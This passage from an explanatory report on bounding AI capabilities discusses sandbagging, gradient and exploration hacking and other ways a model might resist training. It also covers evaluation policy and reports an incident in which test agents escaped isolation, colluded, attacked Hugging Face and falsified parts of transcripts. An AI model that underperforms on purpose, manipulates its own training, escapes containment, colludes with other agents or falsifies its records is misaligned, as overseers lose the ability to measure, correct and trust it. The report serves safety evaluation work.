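To set an upper bound, an evaluator needs a model's score once any sandbagging is removed, but doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues had much more success removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. This doesn't matter for setting a bound, because the evaluator would use the higher score either way.

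Clymer argues that a developer who relies on fine-tuning has to justify two claims. The first is that a model that would hold back on the test tasks would also hold back on the training tasks, so that training acts on the sandbagging. The second is that training removes the sandbagging it acts on. This requires training to penalise underperformance effectively enough that any remaining sandbagging fits within the safety margin.

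Clymer illustrates the first claim with a developer who collects ten dangerous tasks, such as colluding with another AI system or evading a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The developer randomly assigns five tasks to a training half and five to a test half. Suppose collusion is in the test half, and the model still fails at it after training on the five training tasks. The developer can't conclude that the model is unable to collude, because it may have been sandbagging only on that task. In that case, it would have done its best on all the training tasks, so the training would have had no sandbagging to remove.

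If the model sandbags on k of the ten tasks, the chance that all k land in the test half is

C(10 − k, 5) / C(10, 5),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. This is 50 per cent for one task, 22 per cent for two and 8 per cent for three. Random assignment therefore gives good protection against widespread sandbagging but poor protection against a model that holds back on a single important task. Even when a sandbagged task does land in the training half, the effect may not spread to the others. Training the sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' study on tests where they were already doing their best did not restore their performance elsewhere.

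The developer could write many versions of each task and put some in each half. The model would then train on collusion before the collusion test, but the training might teach it a skill it didn't have. Clymer gives the example of a model learning to misbehave whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt, which he thinks even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could learn. If the question is what the model might do without that training, the result could be far too high.

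Long tasks cause another difference between training and testing. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to continue text that somebody else wrote, whereas in the test it continues its own. If it can recognise its own writing, it could in principle imitate the demonstrations well in training and still hold back in the test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* accepts that training and test conditions may never match exactly for tasks with many steps, and leaves open whether advanced models could exploit this. Clymer mentions, as one remedy, inserting human-written passages at unpredictable points in the model's own work.

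### Could a model resist the training?

Clymer's second claim depends on how fine-tuning works. The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would make the right answer more probable, and adjusts the weight in that direction. If the model reasons that it ought to fail the test, that reasoning makes the right answer less probable, so training weakens whatever produces it. Clymer expects this to take few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule.

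To keep sandbagging despite training, the model would have to influence how training changes its weights, which researchers call gradient hacking. In one of Hubinger's examples, a model commits to failing badly at the training task if it detects that its goal has changed. Changing the goal would then make the model's answers worse, so gradient descent would leave the goal unchanged.

Hubinger thinks this would be very difficult. The model would have to predict how arbitrary small changes to its own weights would affect its thinking, and then change its thinking to control those effects. He therefore expects supervised fine-tuning to remain trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability. He makes exceptions for models that can edit their own weights or record their commitments in a database.

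*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports this view with evidence from tamper resistance, the attempt to make models hard to retrain. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.) Developers of tamper-resistant models can freely choose the training data and adjust the weights. One of their methods, Tampering Attack Resistance, searches for weights that fine-tuning attacks will not affect, yet a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the resistance it produces. A model trying to hack its gradients has fewer options, because it can influence only its own outputs and internal signals. If people with this much control can't find weights that resist fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability should find it hard too.

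The argument comes with several caveats:

- Tamper-resistance methods may simply be immature, and better ones might find weights that the current ones miss.
- Developers usually apply them after the main training, whereas a model with goals of its own might emerge earlier.
- Filtering the original training data gives much more lasting resistance, although this works by keeping knowledge out of the model and doesn't seem a plausible way to create one that hides what it knows.
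- The argument covers only supervised fine-tuning on questions with known answers, not the many other ways of training modern models.

The same method held up fairly well in Che and colleagues' tests, but it damaged the model's writing in a way that would make a sandbagging model easy to spot. A commenter on the tamper-resistance argument suggests that a model might also use reinforcement learning to acquire hidden behaviour that supervised fine-tuning can't remove in practice, because nobody knows what triggers it.

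Reinforcement learning is easier to resist than supervised fine-tuning, because a model that avoids every successful approach leaves nothing to reinforce. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that specially built models could resist reinforcement learning on selected skills, though supervised fine-tuning quickly restored those skills.

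Hubinger suggests combining the two kinds of training. Evaluators first train the model on the best demonstrations people can produce, then use reinforcement learning to improve on them. This works against a sandbagging model only if it can't tell which tasks people know how to demonstrate. If it can, it may cooperate on those tasks and hold back on the rest.

### Tasks that people can check but not do

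Carlsmith hypothesizes that if a model can do a task that evaluators can check but can't do themselves, they can, with rare exceptions, get it to do the task with existing training techniques, provided the model isn't wildly superhuman. In his example, nobody on the team knows how to hack a certain computer, but only someone who had hacked it could make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the model secretly knows how, the hypothesis implies that the team should be able to train it to produce the banana.

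The main reason to think training can bring out a skill the model is withholding is that the skill is already there, and checking the model's attempts provides a signal to train on. The main reason for doubt is exploration hacking, in which the model deliberately avoids succeeding during training. If it produces only failed attacks, the team has no success to reward and doesn't know what one would look like.

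Carlsmith is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, but he describes another reason a model might cooperate. It may not know what people can do, especially with help from other AI systems. If it pretends to fail at a task that somebody can demonstrate, the team can use supervised fine-tuning and perhaps change the goals it was trying to protect. The model's uncertainty about the consequences then prevents sandbagging, rather than the strength of the training. This is a weak basis for a bound, because evaluators would have to know how the model weighs those risks.

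The words "with rare exceptions" also matter more for an upper bound than for most other purposes, because an evaluator who wants to rule out a particular skill has to know that it isn't one of the exceptions. A developer who wants useful work from a model can accept a few tasks on which it secretly underperforms.

### When nobody can show or grade the best answer

The case for fine-tuning is therefore strongest for tasks that people can do themselves:

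| What people can do | Training they can use | How a model could still hide its skill |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the best approach | Supervised fine-tuning | Gradient hacking |
| Check success, but not demonstrate it | Reinforcement learning | Exploration hacking |
| Neither | No training that reliably rewards the best work | Giving a weaker answer that looks good |

People can make up for some lack of skill by taking more time. For example, they might spend a week preparing or grading an action that takes a model five minutes. Clymer therefore thinks that demonstrations and grading may become inadequate only once models are highly superhuman. But a model that is worse than people overall may be much better at one thing, such as finding hidden ways to signal to another copy of itself. Human graders might then give full marks to an answer well below the model's best.

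Human demonstrations can also lower a score by teaching the wrong approach. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes a hypothetical test of hard physics problems that a model could solve by deriving an exact formula or by writing a simulation. If all the demonstrations derive formulas, the model will learn to do the same, even if it is much better at simulations. Clymer notes that AI agents work differently from people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where they check their score about eight times as often. Training them to work as people do could make them perform worse even if they aren't sandbagging.

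The testers know where the flaws are in the water company replica, so they can write complete demonstrations of a break-in. They could train the model on some replicas, test it on others with different flaws, and keep the higher of the scores from before and after training. This would be good evidence against sandbagging, although the models that recovered after one demonstration were tested on benchmarks with clear answers, not on week-long attacks. If the task were to find an unknown flaw in widely used software, the testers would have no solution to demonstrate. They could still check whether an exploit worked, but if the model never produced one, they couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability or was sandbagging.

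## How long does a bound hold?

Suppose the water company testers have dealt with sandbagging, and the developer can say that a customer with $5,000 has at most a 5 per cent chance of breaking in. That bound holds for the tools and prices on the day of the test. As people publish more software and computing gets cheaper, the same budget allows more set-ups, so C, the best success rate anyone could get, can rise while the model's weights stay the same.

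C can also fall, for example if the water company replaces its old equipment or the developer withdraws a tool. Anthropic (2023) allowed for something similar in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to conditions for training and releasing models. A model could move to a less strict safety level if defences against the danger improved, but not because another company's model was just as dangerous.

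### What changes after the test

Users can download a better scaffold as soon as somebody publishes it. An upper bound based on the score in Meta's tests would have lasted two months, until Naptime came out.

Developers also add tools themselves. The water company bound depended on customers being unable to fine-tune the model, so it lapses when the developer starts selling fine-tuning. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit of every decision that expands a system's affordances, and they think even a new system prompt could change a system enough to need one. They count the number of people a system reaches as an affordance, so opening a product to the public would also call for an audit.

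Lower prices have the same effect as a larger budget, so the developer could raise the customer's chance of success by cutting its own prices. Each of the testers' trials used the customer's whole $5,000. If the model's price halves, the same money pays for two attempts, and the chance of at least one success could be as high as 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. If the price falls by two-thirds, the customer can afford three attempts, and the chance could be as high as 14.3 per cent, which is above the developer's danger level of 10 per cent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the customer is limited by money, not time.

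The customer can also use other models, including ones released after the test. If the tested model failed at only one step of the break-in, a newer open-weight model might be able to do that step. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that a weaker model can gain from a stronger one's outputs (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*).

A bound on what a hosted model's customers could get it to do is of little use once somebody has published or stolen the weights, as the example of the intelligence agency showed. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want developers of highly capable systems to know where every copy of the weights is. They also consider the possibility that a future system could copy its own weights elsewhere.

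### Testing again

Clymer limits his argument about red teams to stationary deployments. Real deployments change, so he suggests treating them as a series of stationary ones. The developer tests the model under current conditions or somewhat more dangerous ones, and repeats the test as scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve. The developer can also forecast those improvements.

Each bound has to hold until the developer can act on the results of the next test. Suppose a developer tests every six months, takes a month to run the tests and needs another month to strengthen its safeguards. A scaffold published the day after one test could then be in use for almost eight months before the developer responds.

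Re-testing a hosted model is useful because the developer can still change what users can do with it. In 2023, Anthropic planned to stop offering a deployed model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if the model turned out to have been under-elicited and could pass a test for dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a model needs stronger safeguards and no interim measure is adequate, the company will replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards are ready.

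Once a model's weights are published, re-testing it cannot reduce what people can do with it, because people all over the world already have copies. If a re-test showed that a two-year-old open-weight model could break into water companies when run in a new scaffold, the result could still warn those companies and inform the developer's next release. But the original bound has to hold for as long as anyone might want to use the model. OpenAI reduced this problem in its worst-case test of gpt-oss by assuming a strong attacker from the start, but it could not include scaffolds that nobody had yet invented.

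A developer could reduce the problem further by hosting a model for a year before publishing its weights. Outsiders would have time to find better ways of using the model while the developer could still withdraw it. Sharkey and colleagues similarly recommend that a developer release a system in stages, beginning with trusted evaluators, and audit it before each new stage. However, a year of hosting would not show what outsiders could achieve by changing the weights, unless the developer also sold fine-tuning.

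### Setting a safety margin from past gains

A developer can base its safety margin on how much earlier models improved after their first tests. Suppose it re-tested five earlier models after eight months, using the best scaffolds then available, and their scores had risen by 3, 5, 6, 9 and 14 percentage points. Its new model scores 38 per cent on a task where a score of 50 per cent would be dangerous.

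A developer who used the average past gain of 7.4 points as its margin would put the new model at 45.4 per cent and clear it. A developer who used the largest past gain, 14 points, would put the model at 52 per cent and would not clear it.

Even the largest past gain is not a very safe margin. If the next gain comes from the same distribution as the previous five, each of the six is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one has a one in six chance of exceeding 14 points. To reduce this to one in twenty, the developer would need gains from 19 earlier models.

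The next gain may also come from a different distribution than past gains. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so an estimate based on past gains could be too low. The recorded gains are only lower bounds, since a re-test includes only the improvements people have thought of by then.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the margin has to cover several rounds of improvement. At 7.4 points every eight months, the model would gain about 33 points in three years, so the developer could publish the weights only if the model scored below 17 per cent. The gains might well shrink as people use up the easy improvements, but the developer would have to decide whether to publish before it knew if they would.

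### Margins and intervals in Anthropic's policies

A margin of 14 points on one test has no clear equivalent on another, so Anthropic's earlier policies used effective compute instead. A model has K times the effective compute of an earlier one if it improves on the relevant tasks as much as the earlier one would have with K times the training compute. Effective compute resembles the compute-equivalent gain but also includes gains from better training methods.

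In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it was not yet possible to "truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". It planned to rely on a safety buffer, with warning tests meant to trigger when a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

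If the level of concern is 6 units, the warning tests trigger at 1. A model that tests just below 1 can continue training until it reaches almost 4, when the next test is due. The level of concern is then only about 1.5 times higher. If somebody publishes a scaffold worth a fivefold increase in compute, a model at 1 would perform like a model at 5, still below the level of concern. A model at 4 would perform like one at 20, more than three times that level. The buffer therefore gave a finished model that had passed its tests much more protection against later improvements than it gave a half-trained model that somebody might steal.

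Anthropic also designed the tests to be cautious. On tasks that measured whether a model could act autonomously, Anthropic counted one success in ten tries as a pass, because it expected that a 10 per cent success rate could easily be raised. A model with that rate would still fail all ten tries about 35 per cent of the time. The level of concern also included anything the model could do after further elicitation that cost less than 1 per cent as much as its training, or less than $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

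By 2025, a new round of full tests at Anthropic was due after six months of elicitation improvements (previously three), or when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model. Anthropic counted months because it had no way to measure the improvements themselves. Months are a crude measure, since six months with a major breakthrough count the same as six months without one.

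To pass Anthropic's test, a model had to be unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic defined "widely accessible" as available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. The bound therefore did not cover a state with private data. Anthropic did allow for the possibility that customers would fine-tune the model, or that somebody would steal it, in the months after a test, but it described these effects as very difficult to estimate.

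*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic replaced them with a substantially different policy in February 2026. Under the July version (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report presents the evidence about the models' capabilities, the protections in place and the company's reasoning about the remaining risk. The rules for these reports contain no multiple of effective compute and no numerical buffer.

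Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both rules concern new models, so a much better scaffold for an old model would not trigger either, and might not be addressed until the next Risk Report. Because a report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, that could take about seven months.

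The new approach lets Anthropic respond to evidence that a fixed multiple would miss, and it doesn't depend on effective compute, which the company called an open research question. But without a number, outsiders can't check how much margin is left.

### When the test environment is not closed

Re-testing and safety margins mainly account for affordances that people add. But a system may also obtain affordances itself, which is why Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's reachable capabilities from its contextual ones. Evaluators encountered this problem in practice in July 2026.

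OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which several models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed other third-party environments and that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

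METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, so these figures are approximate.

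A bound that assumes a closed environment therefore also depends on the premise that the system cannot get out. If that premise is false, the bound covers only the affordances the testers meant to provide, and C could be much higher with the affordances the system can reach. To support the premise, the developer needs evidence that the environment is secure against this particular model.

In a cyber evaluation, such evidence can easily become circular. A developer might argue that a model is a weak hacker because it failed in a secure environment, and that the environment is secure because the model is a weak hacker. To avoid this, the developer needs separate evidence that the environment is secure, such as failed attempts by skilled people to break out of it, or physical separation from other networks, which doesn't depend on software.

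Large evaluations make the premise harder to satisfy. If each run had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 runs gets out would be 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 per cent. If the agents can also communicate, one success may be enough for all of them to get out.

The confidence limits for repeated failures treat each run as a separate attempt, but 1,200 agents that share what they learn are more like one large team. Even if 1,200 isolated agents had all failed, that would be weak evidence about what such a team could do. To set a bound for many cooperating agents, a developer has to test them together, in an environment that can contain the whole group.

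Evaluators also cannot rely on an agent's own records to confirm that it stayed inside. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, as evaluators often do to measure the most a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is somewhat reassuring about ordinary customers' use of the models, but evaluators who remove such safeguards to improve elicitation also make it easier for a model to reach systems outside the test. OpenAI plans stronger network and access protections, closer monitoring and regular automated security tests of its research infrastructure. It will have to repeat those tests for each more capable model, which may be able to escape an environment that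 contained earlier models.

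## Can anything other than testing set a ceiling?

The bounds discussed so far start from a model failing at some task, so they depend on how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. Developers can also argue for a bound based on how smaller models performed, how a stronger model has behaved in public use, what they left out of the training data, what researchers find inside the model, or what its environment allows.

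### Forecasting a skill from smaller models

Unlike a test, a forecast can cover a model that nobody has trained yet. The most predictable quantity is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, which falls smoothly as developers use more compute. Scores on particular tasks are less regular. Some stay at the level of random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then start to rise, which researchers call emergence. While every existing model still scores at that level, forecasters have no trend to extend.

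Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a partial way round this. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the skill appear at a smaller scale than prompting does, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear at a smaller scale still. They describe a model's score as

score = f + g × max(e − ℓ, 0),

where ℓ is the model's pretraining loss, f is the score from guessing, g is how fast the score rises, and e is the loss at which the skill emerges. They then fit the emergence point as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

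e(D) = k(log D)^α + c.

The constants k, α and c come from fine-tuning small models on varying amounts of data. Reducing D to the few examples that would fit in a prompt then gives a forecast of when the skill will appear without fine-tuning.

They tried this on four standard benchmarks, using saved versions of a model with 3 billion weights to predict when versions with 7 and 13 billion would start scoring above chance. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true emergence point. When they withheld the more capable small models to see how early they could have made the forecast, the method worked with 3.9 to 4.3 times less compute than emergence required on two benchmarks, but only 1.9 to 2.3 times less on the others. Some earlier forecasts were far off.

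An error of 0.1 nats can be large in practice. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for Llama 2 on a hard programming benchmark. They expected the skill to emerge 0.15 nats beyond the largest version, which has 70 billion weights, and estimated that this would take about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta never trained such a model. If 0.15 nats corresponds to more than a fourfold increase in size, a forecast that is off by 0.1 nats, and still counts as successful, could be wrong about the model's size by a factor of more than two.

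The forecast also assumes that users only write prompts. Suppose a skill emerges at a loss of 1.8 with prompting and 2.0 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and that each further 0.1-nat drop in loss adds 20 percentage points to the score. A model with a loss of 1.9 would still score at chance when prompted, as forecast, but would score 20 points above chance if an attacker fine-tuned it. A developer who wants to bound what this attacker could do has to use the fine-tuned curve.

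The models in the study also differed only in size and amount of training. When Snell and colleagues compared two series trained on different text, one acquired the same skill earlier, so a forecast made with one set of training data may not hold for another. They warn that models trained by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, may not follow the pattern either. Fine-tuning may also work less well on tasks that combine many skills, such as long agentic tasks, and most of the dangerous tasks are like this.

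Researchers can forecast much further ahead once a skill has started to improve. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's prediction of a larger model's performance on one such skill, made using models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But these forecasts still depend on the trend continuing. AISI's experts knew how fast models were improving at cyberattacks when they predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy network, but two did. For now, forecasts are useful for deciding when to start testing for a skill, but they are too inaccurate to replace the tests.

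### Comparison with a stronger model in use

A developer who wants to publish model M might point out that a stronger model, N, has been on sale for a year and nobody has used it to shut down a power company. If M does no better than N in any set-up, then M's best success rate, C, is no higher than N's with the same affordances and budget. The fact that nobody has used N this way is evidence that N's rate is low.

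The EU's Code of Practice has a similarly structured rule. According to the online summary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip the independent external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. It has to compare the models' benchmark scores and other characteristics, such as architecture. Companies rarely know such details about a competitor's model, so the rule is mostly useful for comparing a company's own models. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that a developer whose model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" can also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents. The comparison relies on the earlier model's assessment, so any mistake in that assessment carries over to the new model.

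The first difficulty is establishing that M is weaker at the dangerous task. Sharkey and colleagues note that a less capable system may have learned some abilities that a more capable one lacks. The order of models can also depend heavily on the test. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reports that the company's newest model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 per cent. Yet its predecessor, Kimi K3, was far behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In joint British and American tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

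Comparing M and N on the dangerous task itself avoids this difficulty, but that is still a test, and the testers must elicit M's abilities well. If they get less out of M than its users will, M may look weaker than N when it isn't.

The two models must also be available on similar terms. Companies usually sell access to their strongest models through their own servers, where they can block requests and close accounts. A clean record there is evidence about N with its safeguards on. But people who download M can fine-tune it and remove any safeguards it has. NIST reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting offensive operations during the tests, so they did not need to be removed. C for M without restrictions could therefore be higher than C for N with them, even if N is the stronger model in every set-up.

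Finally, nobody knows how many people have tried to misuse N. If 200 people with the same budget made serious attempts and all failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on each person's chance of success is about 1.5 per cent. If only five tried, it is 45 per cent. In both cases, we would see a year without incidents. The record may also be too short. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind the leading ones. On that estimate, a hosted model has been in use for only four to seven months when an open model catches up with it, so an attack that takes a year to prepare would not have happened yet.

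Moonshot set itself a comparative standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model could meet this standard by being weaker than the best hosted models, yet still give people who want unrestricted weights something better than they had. Comparing it with the best open-weight model would be a fairer standard for that group, but would limit only how much the release adds, not how much harm the model could do.

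### Knowledge the model never learned

A developer can filter training data to try to make a model less capable, then cite the filtering as evidence that the model lacks a skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering works for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

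Their filter first looked for terms, such as "pathogen", from a blocklist that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. The simpler and stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in the final phase. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and put some of them back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

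They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original set was a poor measure of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options together. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on general benchmarks did not fall.

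O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The models' scores improved but stayed well below those of the model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering withstood fine-tuning much better than existing methods that remove knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning can consistently undo those methods within several hundred steps, and Che and colleagues needed only 16 steps in one of the cases described earlier.

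Removal after training can even be undone by accident. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal signals whenever a harmful subject comes up. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly brought the hazardous knowledge back, but the same training had no such effect on the filtered models. A likely reason is that circuit breaking only suppresses the knowledge, so further training can restore it, while a filtered model has no such knowledge to recover.

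But a model can use information in its prompt even if it didn't learn it in training. O'Brien and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from summaries of scientific papers that a non-expert would find hard without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped because it stopped models from using the information even when it was supplied. No defence or combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

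The filtering therefore supports a bound only for people who can't give the model the missing information. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could restrict who supplies that information, for example by letting only trusted customers connect the model to a database of sensitive biology. But anyone who downloads the weights can supply whatever documents they have.

The fine-tuning result also covers only attacks of about the size tested, which used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very much, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, because collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. That might stop an amateur,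 but it would not stop the intelligence agency in the earlier example. They also say their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, because a different attack might recover more.

People connected with the study have drawn different conclusions from it. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025), Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien (2026) now thinks filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025, he argued that supplying documents to a model would help an attacker little, because a person who can find the documents can read them. He has since changed his mind, partly because AI agents help him a great deal even though he knows how to code.

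O'Brien's later view fits the results better. The models in the study were small, had no training as chatbots or agents, and were tested only with quizzes. A more capable model could do more with a supplied document, and might work out missing facts from the general chemistry and biology it had kept. A commenter on O'Brien's post raises this second possibility and argues that preventing it would require damaging the model's general knowledge or reasoning.

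Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much skill a large model can retain when its training data is filtered. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from two later stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model then scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often but still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures when The Indian Express reported them.

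This intervention was weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably kept much of K3's hacking knowledge. Cyber skill may also be harder to filter out than biology, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same understanding of code as fixing one. A developer could use these results to show that the filter reduced the model's hacking skill, but not that it removed it, because the model still passed 81 per cent of a hacking test.

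### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's weights and internal signals to work out how it produces its answers. It could in principle support a much broader bound than testing can. If researchers could show that nothing in the weights enables a model to design a pathogen, they would not have to worry that the model was sandbagging or that somebody might find a better prompt.

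So far, studying a model's internals is much better at showing that a skill is present than that it is absent. If researchers disable the part of a model that seems to recognise software flaws, and the model stops recognising them, they have good evidence that it had the skill. If they find no such part, the skill may be absent, or it may take a form that their tools don't detect. To rule out the skill, they would need an account of the whole model that leaves no room for an unknown mechanism, and nobody has one for a large language model.

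Researchers don't fully understand even the difference between missing and hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues write that little research has studied the mechanisms behind deep and shallow ignorance. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a skill their models already had or helps them learn a new one faster. Researchers could easily answer either question if they could read a model's skills from its weights.

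Intervening on a model's internal signals doesn't yet give a clear answer either. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to these signals that would make their filtered models answer correctly. The changes were surprisingly effective when the models could see all the answer options, but not when they couldn't. The researchers suspect that the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice questions rather than biology. They inferred this from the scores, so they still faced the usual problem of interpreting a test.

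The published filtered models could help researchers check their detection methods. Fine-tuning shows that a model that has undergone circuit breaking still has hazardous knowledge, so a useful detector should find it there. The detector should also report none in a filtered model that performs about as badly. Suppose a detector finds the knowledge in 90 per cent of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. If a developer initially saw a 50 per cent chance that its model had the knowledge, a negative result would reduce this to about 9 per cent. That would be valuable evidence, but only if the 90 per cent rate also held for the developer's much larger model and for skills, which may be harder to locate than facts.

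Even a reliable negative result from interpretability would describe only the current weights, not what the model could do after fine-tuning or with a manual in its prompt. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues listed interpretability among the highest research priorities for auditing, but it remains a supplement to testing for claims that a model lacks a skill.

### Limits on the environment

A developer can set a firmer limit on what a system does by restricting its affordances, because some of these limits hold however capable the model is. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each, or 2 terabytes in total, and a device limits all traffic leaving its data centre to 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take at least 200 days, or 50 if the model could compress them to a quarter of their size without losing much performance. The developer can calculate these times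 without knowing how good the model is at hacking.

The calculation assumes that there is no other way out, that the model can't switch off or reprogram the device, and that nobody carries a disk out. Security specialists can check these assumptions directly because they concern computers and people. The assumptions can still be wrong, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents got past the controls on their test environment.

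Each limit also prevents only some harms. A limit of ten gigabytes a day would stop someone from stealing the weights quickly, but it would still allow millions of pages of text, which could include persuasive messages to employees or code for attacking another company. To prevent those harms, the developer would have to restrict who can read the model's output and what they can do with it, which may also make the model less useful.

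Restrictions of this kind bound a system's contextual capabilities. They also bound its reachable capabilities if the system can't loosen them or persuade someone else to. They don't change its absolute capabilities, and the developer may have no idea how large those are. A model that has caused no harm in a year behind the 10-gigabyte limit could be harmless, or it could be excellent at hacking but never have had the opportunity. That year is therefore almost no help in deciding whether it would be safe to connect the model to the internet or publish its weights.

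## How do developers and regulators decide that a capability has been ruled out?

Companies that build the most advanced models restrict what a system can reach and also define capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that call for stronger protections. Before releasing a new model, they decide whether it has reached one. Most of the evidence comes from tests, so the decision depends on how hard the testers tried and on what the company does when the results are inconclusive.

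### How hard testers have to try

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it naive to conclude that outsiders can't do harm with a model just because the company's own testers can't, even in a safe proxy task, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. They ask for elicitation comparable to a motivated bad actor's, but leave open how much is enough. When they test safeguards, they compensate for the difference in effort by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them.

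Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get from a model. Its testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds. They adjust the tests to the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights. OpenAI still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and commits to reassessing its tests as methods improve. If it finds that a model sandbags, it would look for a way to overcome this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored otherwise.

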